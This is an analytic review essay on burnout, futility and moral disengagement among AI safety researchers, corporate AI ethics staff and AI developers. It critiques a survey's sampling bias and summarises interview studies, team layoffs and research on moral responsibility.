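If Greenberg's 80 respondents were a random draw from everyone in these fields, the standard error of a percentage would be the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of answers. For 59 percent and 80 answers that is 0.055, so the usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from 48 to 70 percent. With 60 answers it would run from 47 to 71 percent, and with 110 from 50 to 68 percent. The order of the middle rows in the table therefore means very little, and with 80 answers, impostor feelings and burnout differ by only one person.

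The uncertainty is greater for AI safety workers alone. If they made up half of the 80 respondents and 59 percent of them ticked burnout, the interval would run from 44 to 74 percent. Their share could also have been higher or lower than 59 percent, since the overall figure would be the same if 50 percent of them and 68 percent of the others had ticked burnout, or the reverse.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, but the respondents were not a random sample. People chose whether to take a survey about the psychological difficulties of their work, and those who had such difficulties may have been more willing to take part.

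A survey can overstate burnout if burned-out people are more likely to reply. In a field of 1,000 people, 350 of whom are burned out, a survey sent to everyone might get replies from 5 percent of the 650 who are not burned out (32 or 33 people) and 13.5 percent of those who are (47 people), because burned-out people have more to say on the subject. About 59 percent of the roughly 80 respondents would then be burned out, compared with 35 percent of the field. With response rates this low, the researcher would probably not notice that burned-out people were 2.7 times as likely to reply.

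If a share p of the field is burned out and those people are k times as likely to reply as everyone else, the burned-out share of respondents will be kp / (kp + 1 − p). With p = 0.35 and k = 2.7, this is 0.945 / 1.595, or 0.59. A bigger sample collected in the same way would give the same wrong figure with a narrower interval around it, because the formula doesn't depend on sample size.

Surveys can also understate burnout, because exhausted people may ignore emails. If burned-out workers were half as likely to reply as their colleagues, a reported rate of 59 percent would mean a true rate of 74 percent. Any survey of current workers would also miss people who left the field because of burnout.

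The best evidence on the likely direction of sampling bias comes from universities. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) pooled 148 studies and four databases covering 138,446 people, nearly all of them doctoral students. Some of the original studies used convenience samples, made up of whoever volunteered, while others surveyed a random sample or everyone in a group. On a scale from 0 to 100, average symptom severity was 36 in the convenience samples and nearly 18 points lower in the random or complete ones.

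The paper gives the corresponding gap in prevalence (the share of people above a screening threshold) as 2.61 percent. This figure appears to be a coefficient converted back from a transformed scale, not a gap in percentage points. The same table lists the effect of the pandemic as 1.19, while the text reports a rise from 24.3 to 34.2 percent, and the researchers' arcsine transformation accounts exactly for the mismatch. The same calculation puts prevalence at about 33 percent in convenience samples and 19 percent in random or complete ones.

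A gap of that size would appear if distressed people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to volunteer. If the same held for Greenberg's survey, the true share behind his 59 percent would be about 41 percent, which would still be a serious problem. This estimate is rough. Much of the randomly sampled data came from one large American survey programme, so country and choice of questionnaire may explain part of the gap, and AI safety workers may respond to surveys differently from doctoral students. Still, given the academic evidence, 59 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

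### Existential risk or ordinary research work?

The results started an argument on an online forum for effective altruists. A commenter from outside the field doubted that work on existential risk was unusually harmful to workers. The commenter argued that it is flattering to attribute distress to the exceptional importance of one's work, and that AI safety may simply have reproduced a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers. The commenter cited a table, compiled by a chatbot, in which doctoral students and postdocs reported broadly similar problems.

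Several of the chatbot's figures match the original studies. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021) estimated that 24 percent of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17 percent had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. The chatbot credited both figures to nine studies with 15,626 students, which is right for anxiety, but the depression estimate comes from 16 studies with 23,469 students. The table's figure for loneliness, also 24 percent, is from *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, for which Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022) surveyed 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin in January and February 2021, when the city had been in lockdown for nearly two months.

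The trouble is with what the table compares.

| | Greenberg's survey | Doctoral students and postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 29% picked "hopelessness or depression" | 24% above a screening threshold (Satinsky and colleagues); 30% (Dreisoerner and colleagues) |
| Anxiety | 54% picked "anxiety or worry" | 17% above a screening threshold (Satinsky and colleagues); 30% (Dreisoerner and colleagues) |
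| Loneliness | 32% picked "loneliness or isolation" | 24% severely or very severely lonely (Naumann and colleagues) |

The gap between 54 and 17 percent doesn't show that AI safety workers are more anxious than the students, because the two surveys measured anxiety differently. Greenberg's respondents picked a word from a list, while researchers counted the students who scored above a threshold on a symptom questionnaire. Many people who worry about their work would tick "anxiety or worry" but score well below the threshold for an anxiety disorder.

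The academic figures also vary so much that selective comparisons could support almost any conclusion. Only 4 percent of the Berlin researchers exceeded the threshold for anxiety, compared with 34 percent of the doctoral students in *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*. For depression, the figures were 21 and 57 percent. Answers to questions about what people have done would be easier to compare across fields. *A narrative review of anxiety regulation in PhD students* reports that 36 percent of about 6,300 PhD students in a 2019 survey by the journal *Nature* had sought help for anxiety or depression linked to their studies. Greenberg's team could ask AI safety workers the same question, worded the same way.

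The fairest available comparison is probably of clinical disorders, and it favours AI safety. Greenberg found "very few" likely cases, while around a quarter to a third of early-career researchers score above the screening thresholds. Satinsky and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires find about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do, but halving the rate for academics would still leave it at 12 percent or more. Because "very few" is not a number, the comparison is only weak evidence against another commenter's claim, made in reply to the sceptic, that AI safety has similar or worse rates of distress.

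Most of the difficulties in Greenberg's table also occur among people whose work doesn't involve preventing extinction. Dreisoerner and colleagues describe a university culture that prizes overwork and blurs work with leisure, where young researchers feel guilty about taking breaks. Of the three parts of burnout, they found that a reduced sense of accomplishment was the most severe. In *Exploring relationships*, impostor feelings correlated strongly with anxiety, depression and loneliness. By contrast, hopelessness and fear of death, the two items in Greenberg's table that sound most like reactions to existential risk, were among the least common. When his team asked an open question about difficulties, only about 9 percent of respondents mentioned death.

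That supports the sceptic, though not completely, because a common difficulty can still have an unusual cause in this field. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that there is always more suffering and danger to deal with, so "no amount of work registers as enough". A doctoral student eventually hands in the thesis, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe can always tell herself that another hour might matter. Both would tick the same boxes for guilt and trouble switching off. Another commenter suggested that high stakes cause strain by making people worry, and also motivate them to change careers and work hard.

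### Short fellowships and insecure jobs

The sceptic's critic also argued that academia makes people miserable because it pays badly, trains too many PhDs and offers no job security. AI safety, the critic said, is comparatively well funded and lacks those problems, so if its workers are just as strained, there must be another cause, and existential risk is the obvious candidate.

Many AI safety jobs are insecure. A 2025 estimate found about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, which is probably an undercount. People who run training programmes for the field expected it to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, plus about 300 for other kinds of work. Many of these last only nine to twelve weeks or three to five months, and then the fellow has to apply for an extension, a grant, a job or another fellowship. Among 647 former fellows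 of nine programmes, 21.5 percent had done another such fellowship at some point.

The number of fellowships makes insecurity look more widespread than it is, because it covers a whole year, while the estimate of 1,100 permanent and semi-permanent jobs is for a single moment. If the average research fellowship were full-time and lasted three months, 2,000 to 2,500 fellowships a year would occupy 500 to 625 people at any one time. That is still about half the number of people in permanent and semi-permanent jobs.

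MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, accepted about 15 percent of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4 to 7 percent. Roughly three quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months. MATS followed up one group of 18 fellows five months after their extension and found that six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The unemployed made up 17 percent of the group, but with an interval of about 6 to 39 percent, the sample is too small to give a reliable unemployment rate for the field. MATS also reports that about 80 percent of its former fellows remain in AI safety, a figure that would include someone who had moved through three temporary positions in two years.

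Doctoral students are in a similar position. In *How is your thesis going?*, more than 80 percent of roughly 500 PhD students worried about the lack of permanent or long-term posts. Their average score for job insecurity was 8.76, compared with 5.67 in a sample of workers at small and medium-sized German companies. Postdocs tend to have contracts lasting years, so a fellow on a three-month stipend may have less job security than they do, even if the stipend is generous.

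This undermines the critic's argument, because AI safety does have the insecurity it was supposed to lack. But it doesn't follow that insecurity causes the strain, and the evidence that it does so in universities is weaker than one might expect. Dreisoerner and colleagues blame short contracts and competition for posts largely by elimination, because age, gender, discipline and other personal characteristics explained so little. They also grouped countries by working conditions for young researchers, from systems with secure, structured contracts to ones that depend on grants, and found no significant difference in reported distress between the groups. In their data, American researchers, who mostly depend on grants, reported slightly less distress than researchers elsewhere.

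Naumann and colleagues measured burnout with a validated scale, the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory. Researchers who were dissatisfied with their career prospects had higher scores for depression and anxiety. In the final analysis of burnout, the associated factors were satisfaction with supervision, work-life balance and holidays, but not career prospects. People in structured doctoral programmes reported less burnout than those doing individual doctorates. The analysis was exploratory and surveyed people only once, so burned-out researchers may have rated everything about their jobs more harshly. If the pattern is real, a longer contract might make a young safety researcher less anxious without doing much for her exhaustion, while a supervisor who made sure she left work on time might help with that.

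To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same burnout scale to AI safety researchers and other AI researchers, comparing people with permanent posts and people on short grants in each group. If job insecurity causes burnout, people on short grants should score worse whatever they study. If existential risk causes it, safety researchers should score worse even when they have permanent posts. If both contribute, safety researchers on short grants should score worst.

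Greenberg's team could run an easier test on its existing data by comparing respondents who work on AI with those who work on animal welfare, whose work also deals with suffering on an enormous scale but not with the prospect of extinction. With 40 people in each group, however, a gap smaller than about 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Neither explanation fits someone like Marta. She has a salaried job at a large company, not a fellowship about to run out, and she isn't anxious about the end of the world. She found a specific fault, reported it, and got no answer. That is closer to the lack of control that Maslach and Leiter connect with burnout. To measure it, researchers would have to ask about it directly, for instance with a question about what happened to the last problem each respondent reported.

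## Interviews with company AI ethics staff

Researchers have been interviewing company AI ethics staff since about 2020. They asked mainly about procedures, colleagues and product decisions, and rarely about health, so nobody can tell from the interviews how many staff are burned out. But the interviewees described in detail how staff can come to feel that their work achieves nothing, which Greenberg's survey could not capture.

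### Studies from 2021 to 2024

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on fairness and accountability projects, with a focus on major companies. Interviewees most often complained about a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, misaligned incentives, and decision-makers who acted only under outside pressure. They wanted to change their companies, but trying to do so might not advance their careers there. When the researchers presented early results at a machine learning conference, workshop participants recommended giving staff at several levels veto power. Strain is not among the study's main findings.

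*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, 21 with people who worked on AI ethics and four with machine learning staff who did not. The researchers call the ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because their companies gave them little authority and they had to win support for AI ethics one colleague at a time. The main finding is that these employees personally bear the risk of raising ethical problems. Dave (a pseudonym), who had started the AI ethics work at his company, realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He found the stress too much and left.

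Fewer than one in six of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted agreed to talk. Many of the others cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Former employees can speak more freely, and some left because they were unhappy, which probably makes the accounts more negative. But the people with the most to fear from their employers may have stayed silent.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Five of them did ethics work as contractors or volunteers. Ethics staff had become good at building tests, review procedures and reusable tools, but they mostly got changes made when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis.

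Ahlawat and colleagues also write that ethics staff rely heavily on "aggressive personal initiative and emotional labor", and that the work may be exhausting and demoralising. However, they list this as a topic for future research, and their own questions were about organisations, so it is a plausible guess made after 26 interviews rather than a finding.

### How the work comes to seem futile

Few of the interviewees met open opposition. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, told Ali et al. that her coworkers were happy to help. Coworkers can therefore agree with an ethics worker in a meeting and still release the product unchanged.

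Product teams own the products that ethics staff evaluate. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement requires little from a product team, while a fix competes with new features and the release date. One engineer's team got a fairness measure built into the system their company used to compare versions of its products, but that didn't mean anyone acted on the results. An applied scientist who joined a high-priority launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

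At companies with established reviews, product teams had to hand over risk assessments and test results before launch, and some senior leaders read them closely enough to ask about cherry-picked data. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that formal reviews gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, though product teams kept the final say.

Many interviewees thought this was appropriate. They saw themselves as providers of information and believed that product managers were better placed to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness. Someone who sincerely holds that view doesn't feel moral distress when a manager overrules her, and can count an accurate report as a success. But people may also adopt this view after losing enough arguments, and a researcher can't distinguish the two cases from a single interview.

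Product managers have targets, usually for revenue, users or time spent on the platform, and ethics work rarely helps meet them. In an invented example, a voice assistant fails on 5 percent of requests from most users and on 20 percent from speakers of one dialect, who make up 2 percent of users. The overall failure rate is 5.3 percent. If an ethics team closes the gap, failures among those speakers fall by three quarters, but the overall rate only falls to 5.0 percent. A manager who watches the overall rate will see a small gain for a lot of work. An engineer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had this problem with a plan to promote better local civic content. The product team resisted the plan because such a small share of content would not affect its main goals.

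Ethics staff have to supply their own numbers, and good ones are hard to get. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw none while he was there. Other interviewees recommended fairness tests to engineers, who asked whether the passing score was 80 or 85 percent. Often neither the law nor the research provided a threshold.

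Ethics staff depend on colleagues' goodwill when they have no authority or target. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, described having to message engineers often enough to get things done without annoying them. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. A member of Google's ethics staff told Tech Brew (2022) much the same, and added that teams he failed to persuade kept making the product.

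Relying on goodwill also means that ethics staff work with the teams that welcome them, and there is no reason to think those teams have the most dangerous products. Siva, a director at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced in his well-managed company. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

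Teams that do ask for help often ask late, after they have trained the model and set a launch date. Collecting better data would take months, so they can only patch the problem. At one company, somebody added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Late involvement also means the ethics worker brings bad news a week before the deadline, which is unlikely to encourage the team to invite her earlier next time. Gabriel, who came to ethics work from philosophy, thought most of the anger would disappear if teams came to review at the start.

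Reorganisations disrupt most office jobs, but they do more damage to ethics work when it relies on personal relationships. A right to review products can pass to the next person in the post, but when a friendly engineer moves to another division, somebody has to start again with her replacement. James had three managers in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

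In the job demands-resources model, ethics staff lack resources such as control and feedback. They also face extra demands because, lacking authority, they rely on persuasion, workshops, favours and tactful reminders, often on top of their official duties. A rule requiring early review could ease both problems if the company enforced it.

Some of the ethics staff's recommendations do succeed. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who says a regulation requires something can override any number of unhappy executives. Companies also gave ethics staff more freedom in a crisis, and some temporary fixes grew into lasting projects. Getting that freedom only after the harm is public is probably both welcome and frustrating, especially as staff at different companies said that some of the faults that later made headlines in generative AI products were known before release.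 Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, complained in LinkedIn News' *The dark side of AI* that successes in this job always go unnoticed, while the ethics team is blamed for failures.

### The 2022 burnout report

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (2022), Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review reported that after two years at Google, Mitchell began to have regular breakdowns, which she had never had before. A therapist helped her see that she was burned out, and she took medical leave.

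BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* dates Mitchell's arrival at Google to 2016, which puts the breakdowns around 2018, well before the company's public fight with her team. It also describes broad support among Google employees for her early work on ethics. Losing her job therefore did not cause her exhaustion, which came despite her colleagues' support.

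By 2022, Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the study by Rakova and colleagues, was running Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. She said that she had "burned out really hard at one point" and that it almost felt impossible to take a break, according to *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022), in which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarizes the report. In *How to survive as an AI ethicist*, Heikkilä's companion piece in the newsletter The Algorithm, Chowdhury says that trying to follow every social media argument about the latest AI system is also exhausting, and she advises colleagues to skip some of them. The newsletter also describes a near-constant barrage of aggressive criticism online, which the interview studies barely mention.

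Gupta told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in responsible AI teams. He consulted for such teams and was in a good position to notice, but he gave no figures. Mitchell and Chowdhury are also unusual because both were well-known leaders, who had more influence than most of their staff and probably received more abuse from strangers.

People elsewhere in AI complained of burnout too. A few months later, Nathan Lambert, a machine learning scientist at Hugging Face, wrote about the pace of the whole field and said everyone seemed extremely motivated and extremely close to burning out. Some of the exhaustion in ethics teams may therefore come from the frantic pace of AI work at the time.

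### Dismissals and closed teams

Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

Companies then began to cut or split up whole teams. In September 2022 Meta cut the team that looked for ethical problems in its products, a year after a vice-president had praised it, as Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. Elon Musk took over Twitter the following month, and within about a week the company laid off Chowdhury and nearly all of her team. She later said they had been right to worry about the new leadership. In remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, she complained that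 people mistook her team's scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team. In early 2024 Google split up the group of about 30 people who reviewed its products against its AI principles, and *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that only 10 percent of them stayed where they were.

The work may continue after a company closes an ethics team. Most of the Google reviewers moved elsewhere in the company, and Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. The layoffs also affected other teams. Twitter laid off about half of its employees that November, and Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs. A company that needs to save money looks for teams that don't bring in revenue, so it may close an ethics team without being hostile to ethics.

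Several of the AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 lost their jobs shortly before or after the interview. One said that the teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". At one company, a full-time ethics employee was laid off, and a colleague was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer. Ethics workers who hear such stories may reasonably doubt that their own work will last, even if it is going well. Tests built into a company's shared software probably have a better chance of lasting after the staff who made them leave than a network of personal contacts does.

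### Ethical fatigue in a 2025 dissertation

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that went online in June 2026, includes exhaustion as a separate theme. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine people who develop, manage or advise on AI, though her table of participants lists ten and one passage mentions eleven. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes each and covered the causes of bias and possible remedies. Several participants described what she calls ethical fatigue, the strain of holding on to moral commitments in a workplace that undervalues them. An AI architect said that "you get tired of bringing up fairness" when every meeting ends with performance targets and deadlines.

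The dissertation confirms the earlier accounts of deadlines, targets and weak enforcement. It also reports the same weariness among people outside ethics teams. The participants were data scientists, company founders, consultants, a project manager and the architect, and none is listed as a member of an in-house ethics team. An engineer who keeps raising fairness as a side concern may tire of it as a specialist does, perhaps sooner, because nobody has assigned her that work. One participant was more positive and described ethics checks that worked well as a regular part of software development.

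This is weak evidence of burnout. Ethical fatigue came up outside the study's three research questions, and no participant filled in a burnout questionnaire. The participants also presumably care more about bias in AI than most of their colleagues do, since they agreed to spend an hour talking about it.

Malone-Gawu argues that repeated conflict between principle and productivity leads people to disengage, resign themselves or rationalise. Rationalising would be a route from strain to moral disengagement. She may be right, but she did not follow anyone over time. One data scientist told her that spotting a bias often changes nothing because the product still has to ship. She reads this as awareness turning into resignation, but it could equally be an accurate description of a job without authority.

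*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a preprint from November 2026, examines the use of AI against human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. In this field too, some ethical concerns led to changes in the systems, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped. This complicates the explanation in earlier studies, which mostly attribute the failure to act on ethical concerns to commercial incentives and weak authority.

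They explain this by saying that professions differ in what they recognise as an ethical problem. For example, some systems search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator may see an imperfect but useful lead, while an engineer may see a question of accuracy and a support worker may see a danger to women whom the police might wrongly target. If the engineer treats the matter as technical, it may never reach an ethics review.

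This suggests that authority would only partly relieve the sense of futility. An ethics worker with a veto would still have to get colleagues to see the problem, and a colleague who ignores her may not have understood that she was raising an ethical issue. None of this refutes the earlier studies, since a social media company has commercial pressures that a survivors' charity lacks. Neither of these recent studies focuses on dedicated ethics teams, so the newest interviews from inside such teams are still those that Ahlawat and colleagues finished in July 2023.

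### The burden on women and minorities

According to The Algorithm, women and people of colour tend to be drawn to AI ethics jobs, and dealing with racist and sexist technology can be especially taxing for them. The subject can be personal. People of Color in Tech (2023) recounts how Joy Buolamwini, as a graduate student at MIT, found that facial recognition systems worked on her white male colleagues but could not recognise her own face. She later founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns for fair and accountable AI.

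Ayesha, a Black woman, told Ali and colleagues that the work "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination. She felt that she had to speak up whenever something terrible was happening anywhere in the company. Some of the criticism she received in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist posts online, and she had to answer it gracefully because she needed people's cooperation. This is emotional labour that a white colleague presenting the same test results might not have had to do.

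Members of minorities may also take on a second, unofficial job. BloombergQuint describes Gebru and Mitchell as advocates for inclusion inside Google as well as researchers. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru recalled that several people had warned her about Google Research before she joined, and that she was already dreading it. Tech Workers Coalition's *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022) describes the time employees spend on discrimination complaints, and criticises performance reviews that take no account of the care work that fell on women during the pandemic. One of Malone-Gawu's participants described ending up as "the conscience in the room", which "gets heavy".

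Employers can make matters worse by treating a complaint as a sign that the employee is unwell. The New Republic cites an NBC News investigation in which Google employees who had reported racial or gender discrimination said that human resources advised them to get counselling and take medical leave. Medical leave may have been right for Mitchell, who was having breakdowns, but when a complaint is accurate, leave removes the person who reported the problem without fixing it.

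These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. Much of the testimony concerns Google, and many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's case as proof of the risk. Dave, who left his job because of the pressure, is a white man. No study here compared burnout scores among ethics staff by sex or race, so the size of any difference is unknown. The evidence is stronger for the extra work and the hostility, which people can describe directly, than for a higher rate of burnout.

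### A comparison with diversity and inclusion staff

Rakova and colleagues compare responsible AI with companies' diversity and inclusion work, which aims to recruit and keep a more varied workforce and to see that colleagues treat one another fairly. They make the comparison because both fields began with high-level principles and dedicated posts, then faced doubts about whether they achieved anything beyond appearances. Unlike AI ethics staff, diversity and inclusion staff have been surveyed about burnout.

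Pemberton and Kisamore (2022), in *Assessing burnout in diversity and inclusion professionals*, surveyed 64 people who did this work full-time. They were more exhausted than other professionals, but they also had a greater sense of professional efficacy. On average, then, they leaned towards the Overextended profile and away from full Burnout. (An average can hide a mixture, and some of the 64 may well have felt both exhausted and useless.)

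People can be worn out by value-driven work inside a company and still believe they are useful, so an ethics worker who says she is exhausted does not necessarily think her work is pointless. Mitchell's description of her breakdowns fits exhaustion, and Heikkilä does not quote her as saying that her research was useless.

Ethics staff might not score as high on efficacy as diversity staff. Someone who runs a mentoring scheme can see a colleague get promoted and may be thanked for it, while an ethics worker who prevents a biased loan decision gets no such sign that it mattered. If visible results sustain diversity staff, AI ethics staff should be about as exhausted but feel less effective. If a sense of purpose is enough, the two groups should have similar scores. No one has yet given ethics teams the questionnaire that would settle this.

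The survey also found more burnout among people who had unclear duties, faced conflicting demands, got little support from top management, or felt like tokens. Ethics staff describe all four problems. Their arrangements with product teams change from project to project, they are supposed to slow down launches that their employer wants to speed up, their teams depend on the backing of particular executives, and some of them are the one person in the room expected to raise ethical concerns. They are probably at least as burned out as the diversity staff. Pemberton and Kisamore recommend clear roles and visible support from leaders, which seems sensible, though the 64 respondents were a convenience sample and the results are only correlations.

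The high efficacy scores may also make the job look better than it is, because the survey missed anyone who had already given up diversity work as hopeless. A similar survey of AI ethics staff at Dave's old company would have missed him because he had left.

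## Interviews on how AI developers handle moral responsibility

Ethics staff describe colleagues who agree with them but change nothing. Several research teams have interviewed the engineers, data scientists and managers who build AI systems about the harm their work might do, and one team sorted the answers into moral engagement and moral disengagement. Because most of the interviewees are builders, the interviews provide more evidence about these colleagues than about ethics staff.

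### Developers of health-care tools

In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) analysed interviews with 40 people at 15 American organisations that made predictive tools for health care. The interviews took place between July 2019 and July 2020, and 16 of the participants were senior managers. The interviewers asked about the benefits, harms and regulation of the tools, but not directly about responsibility, so participants raised that subject themselves. This makes rehearsed answers less likely, but a developer who didn't mention responsibility may still have felt responsible.

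The researchers developed their codes from the transcripts. At least two of them coded each interview independently, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a statement as moral engagement if it showed awareness of a moral issue, recognition that interests could conflict, acceptance of responsibility, or a link between that responsibility and the speaker's own values.

One developer recognised that telling people to do the wrong thing in health care has "a lot of consequences". Another accepted some responsibility, saying that if a tool wrongly flags someone for a gruelling treatment, the blame "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". A third had steered a separate team away from building models that predicted cost.

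In the team's later count, 70 percent of the 40 participants said something that showed moral engagement, but most of those statements showed only awareness. The 2022 paper is more positive, reporting that almost all statements of awareness also acknowledged some responsibility, or at least recognised that developers could help cause harm. The difference probably comes from including that recognition, since a developer can know that her model might hurt patients and still think the hospital should prevent it. Few participants described doing anything about a harm.

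The researchers coded a statement as disengagement if it played down a harm or placed responsibility for it elsewhere. They found eight types, which differ from Bandura's eight mechanisms.

| Type of statement | What a developer said, in brief | Closest mechanism | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Stolen financial data can ruin a life more easily than most leaked diagnoses | Advantageous comparison | Good |
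| Status quo is worse | A doctor's gut decision is scarier than a computer's | Advantageous comparison | Forced if the tool really does better than doctors |
| Risks justified by benefits | Machine learning has hurt minorities, but medicine has much to gain | Moral justification | Fair, though the speaker describes the harm bluntly |
| Not in my AI | Bias may matter more for other technologies than for decision support | Distortion of consequences | Forced if the risk really is small |
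| Machine learning doesn't make decisions | The clinician decides whether to treat | Displacement of responsibility | Partly forced, as the clinician is not the developer's boss |
| Off-label use | Harm depends on the users' motives | Displacement of responsibility | Forced, as users have no authority over the developer |
| Not my job | "I'm not like a health economist" | Diffusion of responsibility | Forced if the speaker is only admitting ignorance |
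| Regulation prevents harms | Federal law already forbids the misuse | Displacement of responsibility | Good if nobody checks that the law works |

None of the types corresponds to euphemistic labelling, dehumanisation or blaming the victim. Half of them obscure responsibility, and three reinterpret the conduct. Among Bandura's Italian schoolchildren, obscuring responsibility had the weakest link with delinquency and reinterpreting the conduct had the strongest. Nichol and colleagues say they do not claim that Bandura's mechanism was at work in anyone they interviewed, only that the interviewees' statements resemble ones other researchers have called moral disengagement.

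The developer who relied on federal law shows why this caution is sensible, since one remark in an hour-long interview is a weak basis for classifying anybody. The developer had raised a worry with the company and discussed it before accepting that the law covered it. Elsewhere in the interview, they said they probably wouldn't work there if the products didn't also benefit patients. The researchers use the remark about the law to illustrate disengagement and the remark about patients to illustrate engagement. They report almost no overlap between the people who made the two kinds of statement, yet two of the eight people quoted as examples of disengagement also appear in their account of engagement.

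In a companion paper, Nichol and colleagues (2023) add that developers saw some causes of harm as inescapable features of health care and business. Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement do not include inevitability. The closest is attribution of blame, which can include blaming circumstances. However, a developer who says that hospitals want to save money is also describing her market correctly.

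### Bright and dark pictures of the future

Developers differ in whether they think about later harm or put it aside. In 2018 and 2019, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 64 AI creators and five executives for *Bright and Dark Imagining*. About half mainly pictured a bright future for their ideas and about 30 percent mainly pictured a dark one, though many did some of both.

The researchers trace the difference to surprises at work. Barry built a neural network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and found that it also sorted the drugs into groups, which he hadn't designed it to do. Such surprises are common in technical work, and they left developers feeling awe. Josh, who was writing navigation software for a health-care robot, was instead surprised by users. At his first session with them, he saw fear in their eyes, and he began to put ease of use ahead of accuracy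 and performance.

Developers with bright pictures tended to treat harm as a problem for other people or the distant future. They favoured general safeguards, such as refusing military projects, adding an off switch or asking for new laws, and otherwise developed their ideas without restriction. Those with dark pictures felt personally responsible and built limits into the system they were working on.

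Some of the bright remarks resemble moral disengagement. Matthew expected AI to displace only a tiny percentage of workers each year, which could be distortion of consequences, but his forecast might also prove right. Nick pointed out that people can print guns with a 3D printer and that bad people misuse every invention. This puts responsibility on users, who again have no authority over him, so it only loosely matches displacement of responsibility. Jack, who modelled how proteins fit together, is the most convincing case. He kept moral issues at the back of his mind and said that if he let them influence him, he "might not be working in this field". This is close to Bandura's theory because Jack himself links setting moral issues aside to being able to continue his work.

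The account of surprises relies on what people remembered. A developer who already worries about users is more likely to notice a frightened one and to remember the encounter years later. A company could test the explanation by randomly assigning some engineers to attend user sessions, then comparing the limits that both groups build into their products. If Hagtvedt and colleagues are right, having engineers attend these sessions would be an inexpensive way to make harm harder to ignore. That result would also fit the effect of distance in Milgram's experiments.

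In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), interviewees who raised moral issues also tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks. Many others thought morality lay outside technical work.

Other developers see both sides of a moral question and can't decide between them. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. She describes their work as morally ambivalent because reasonable arguments support opposite courses of action. None of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement fits this ambivalence, since people who feel torn are still judging what they do. A developer might eventually become disengaged if she tires of the conflict and adopts whichever argument lets her finish the project, but researchers would have to follow the same developers over time to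 see this happen.

Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) report in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* that 27 of 40 developers had been unsure of the right thing to do with a model or dataset at some point in the previous five years. Most of these 27 faced a dilemma between two or more options. Fewer experienced moral distress, meaning they knew what was right but couldn't do it. Among ethics staff, moral distress might well be more common than dilemmas.

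### The problem of many hands

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought somebody outside their team should deal with it.

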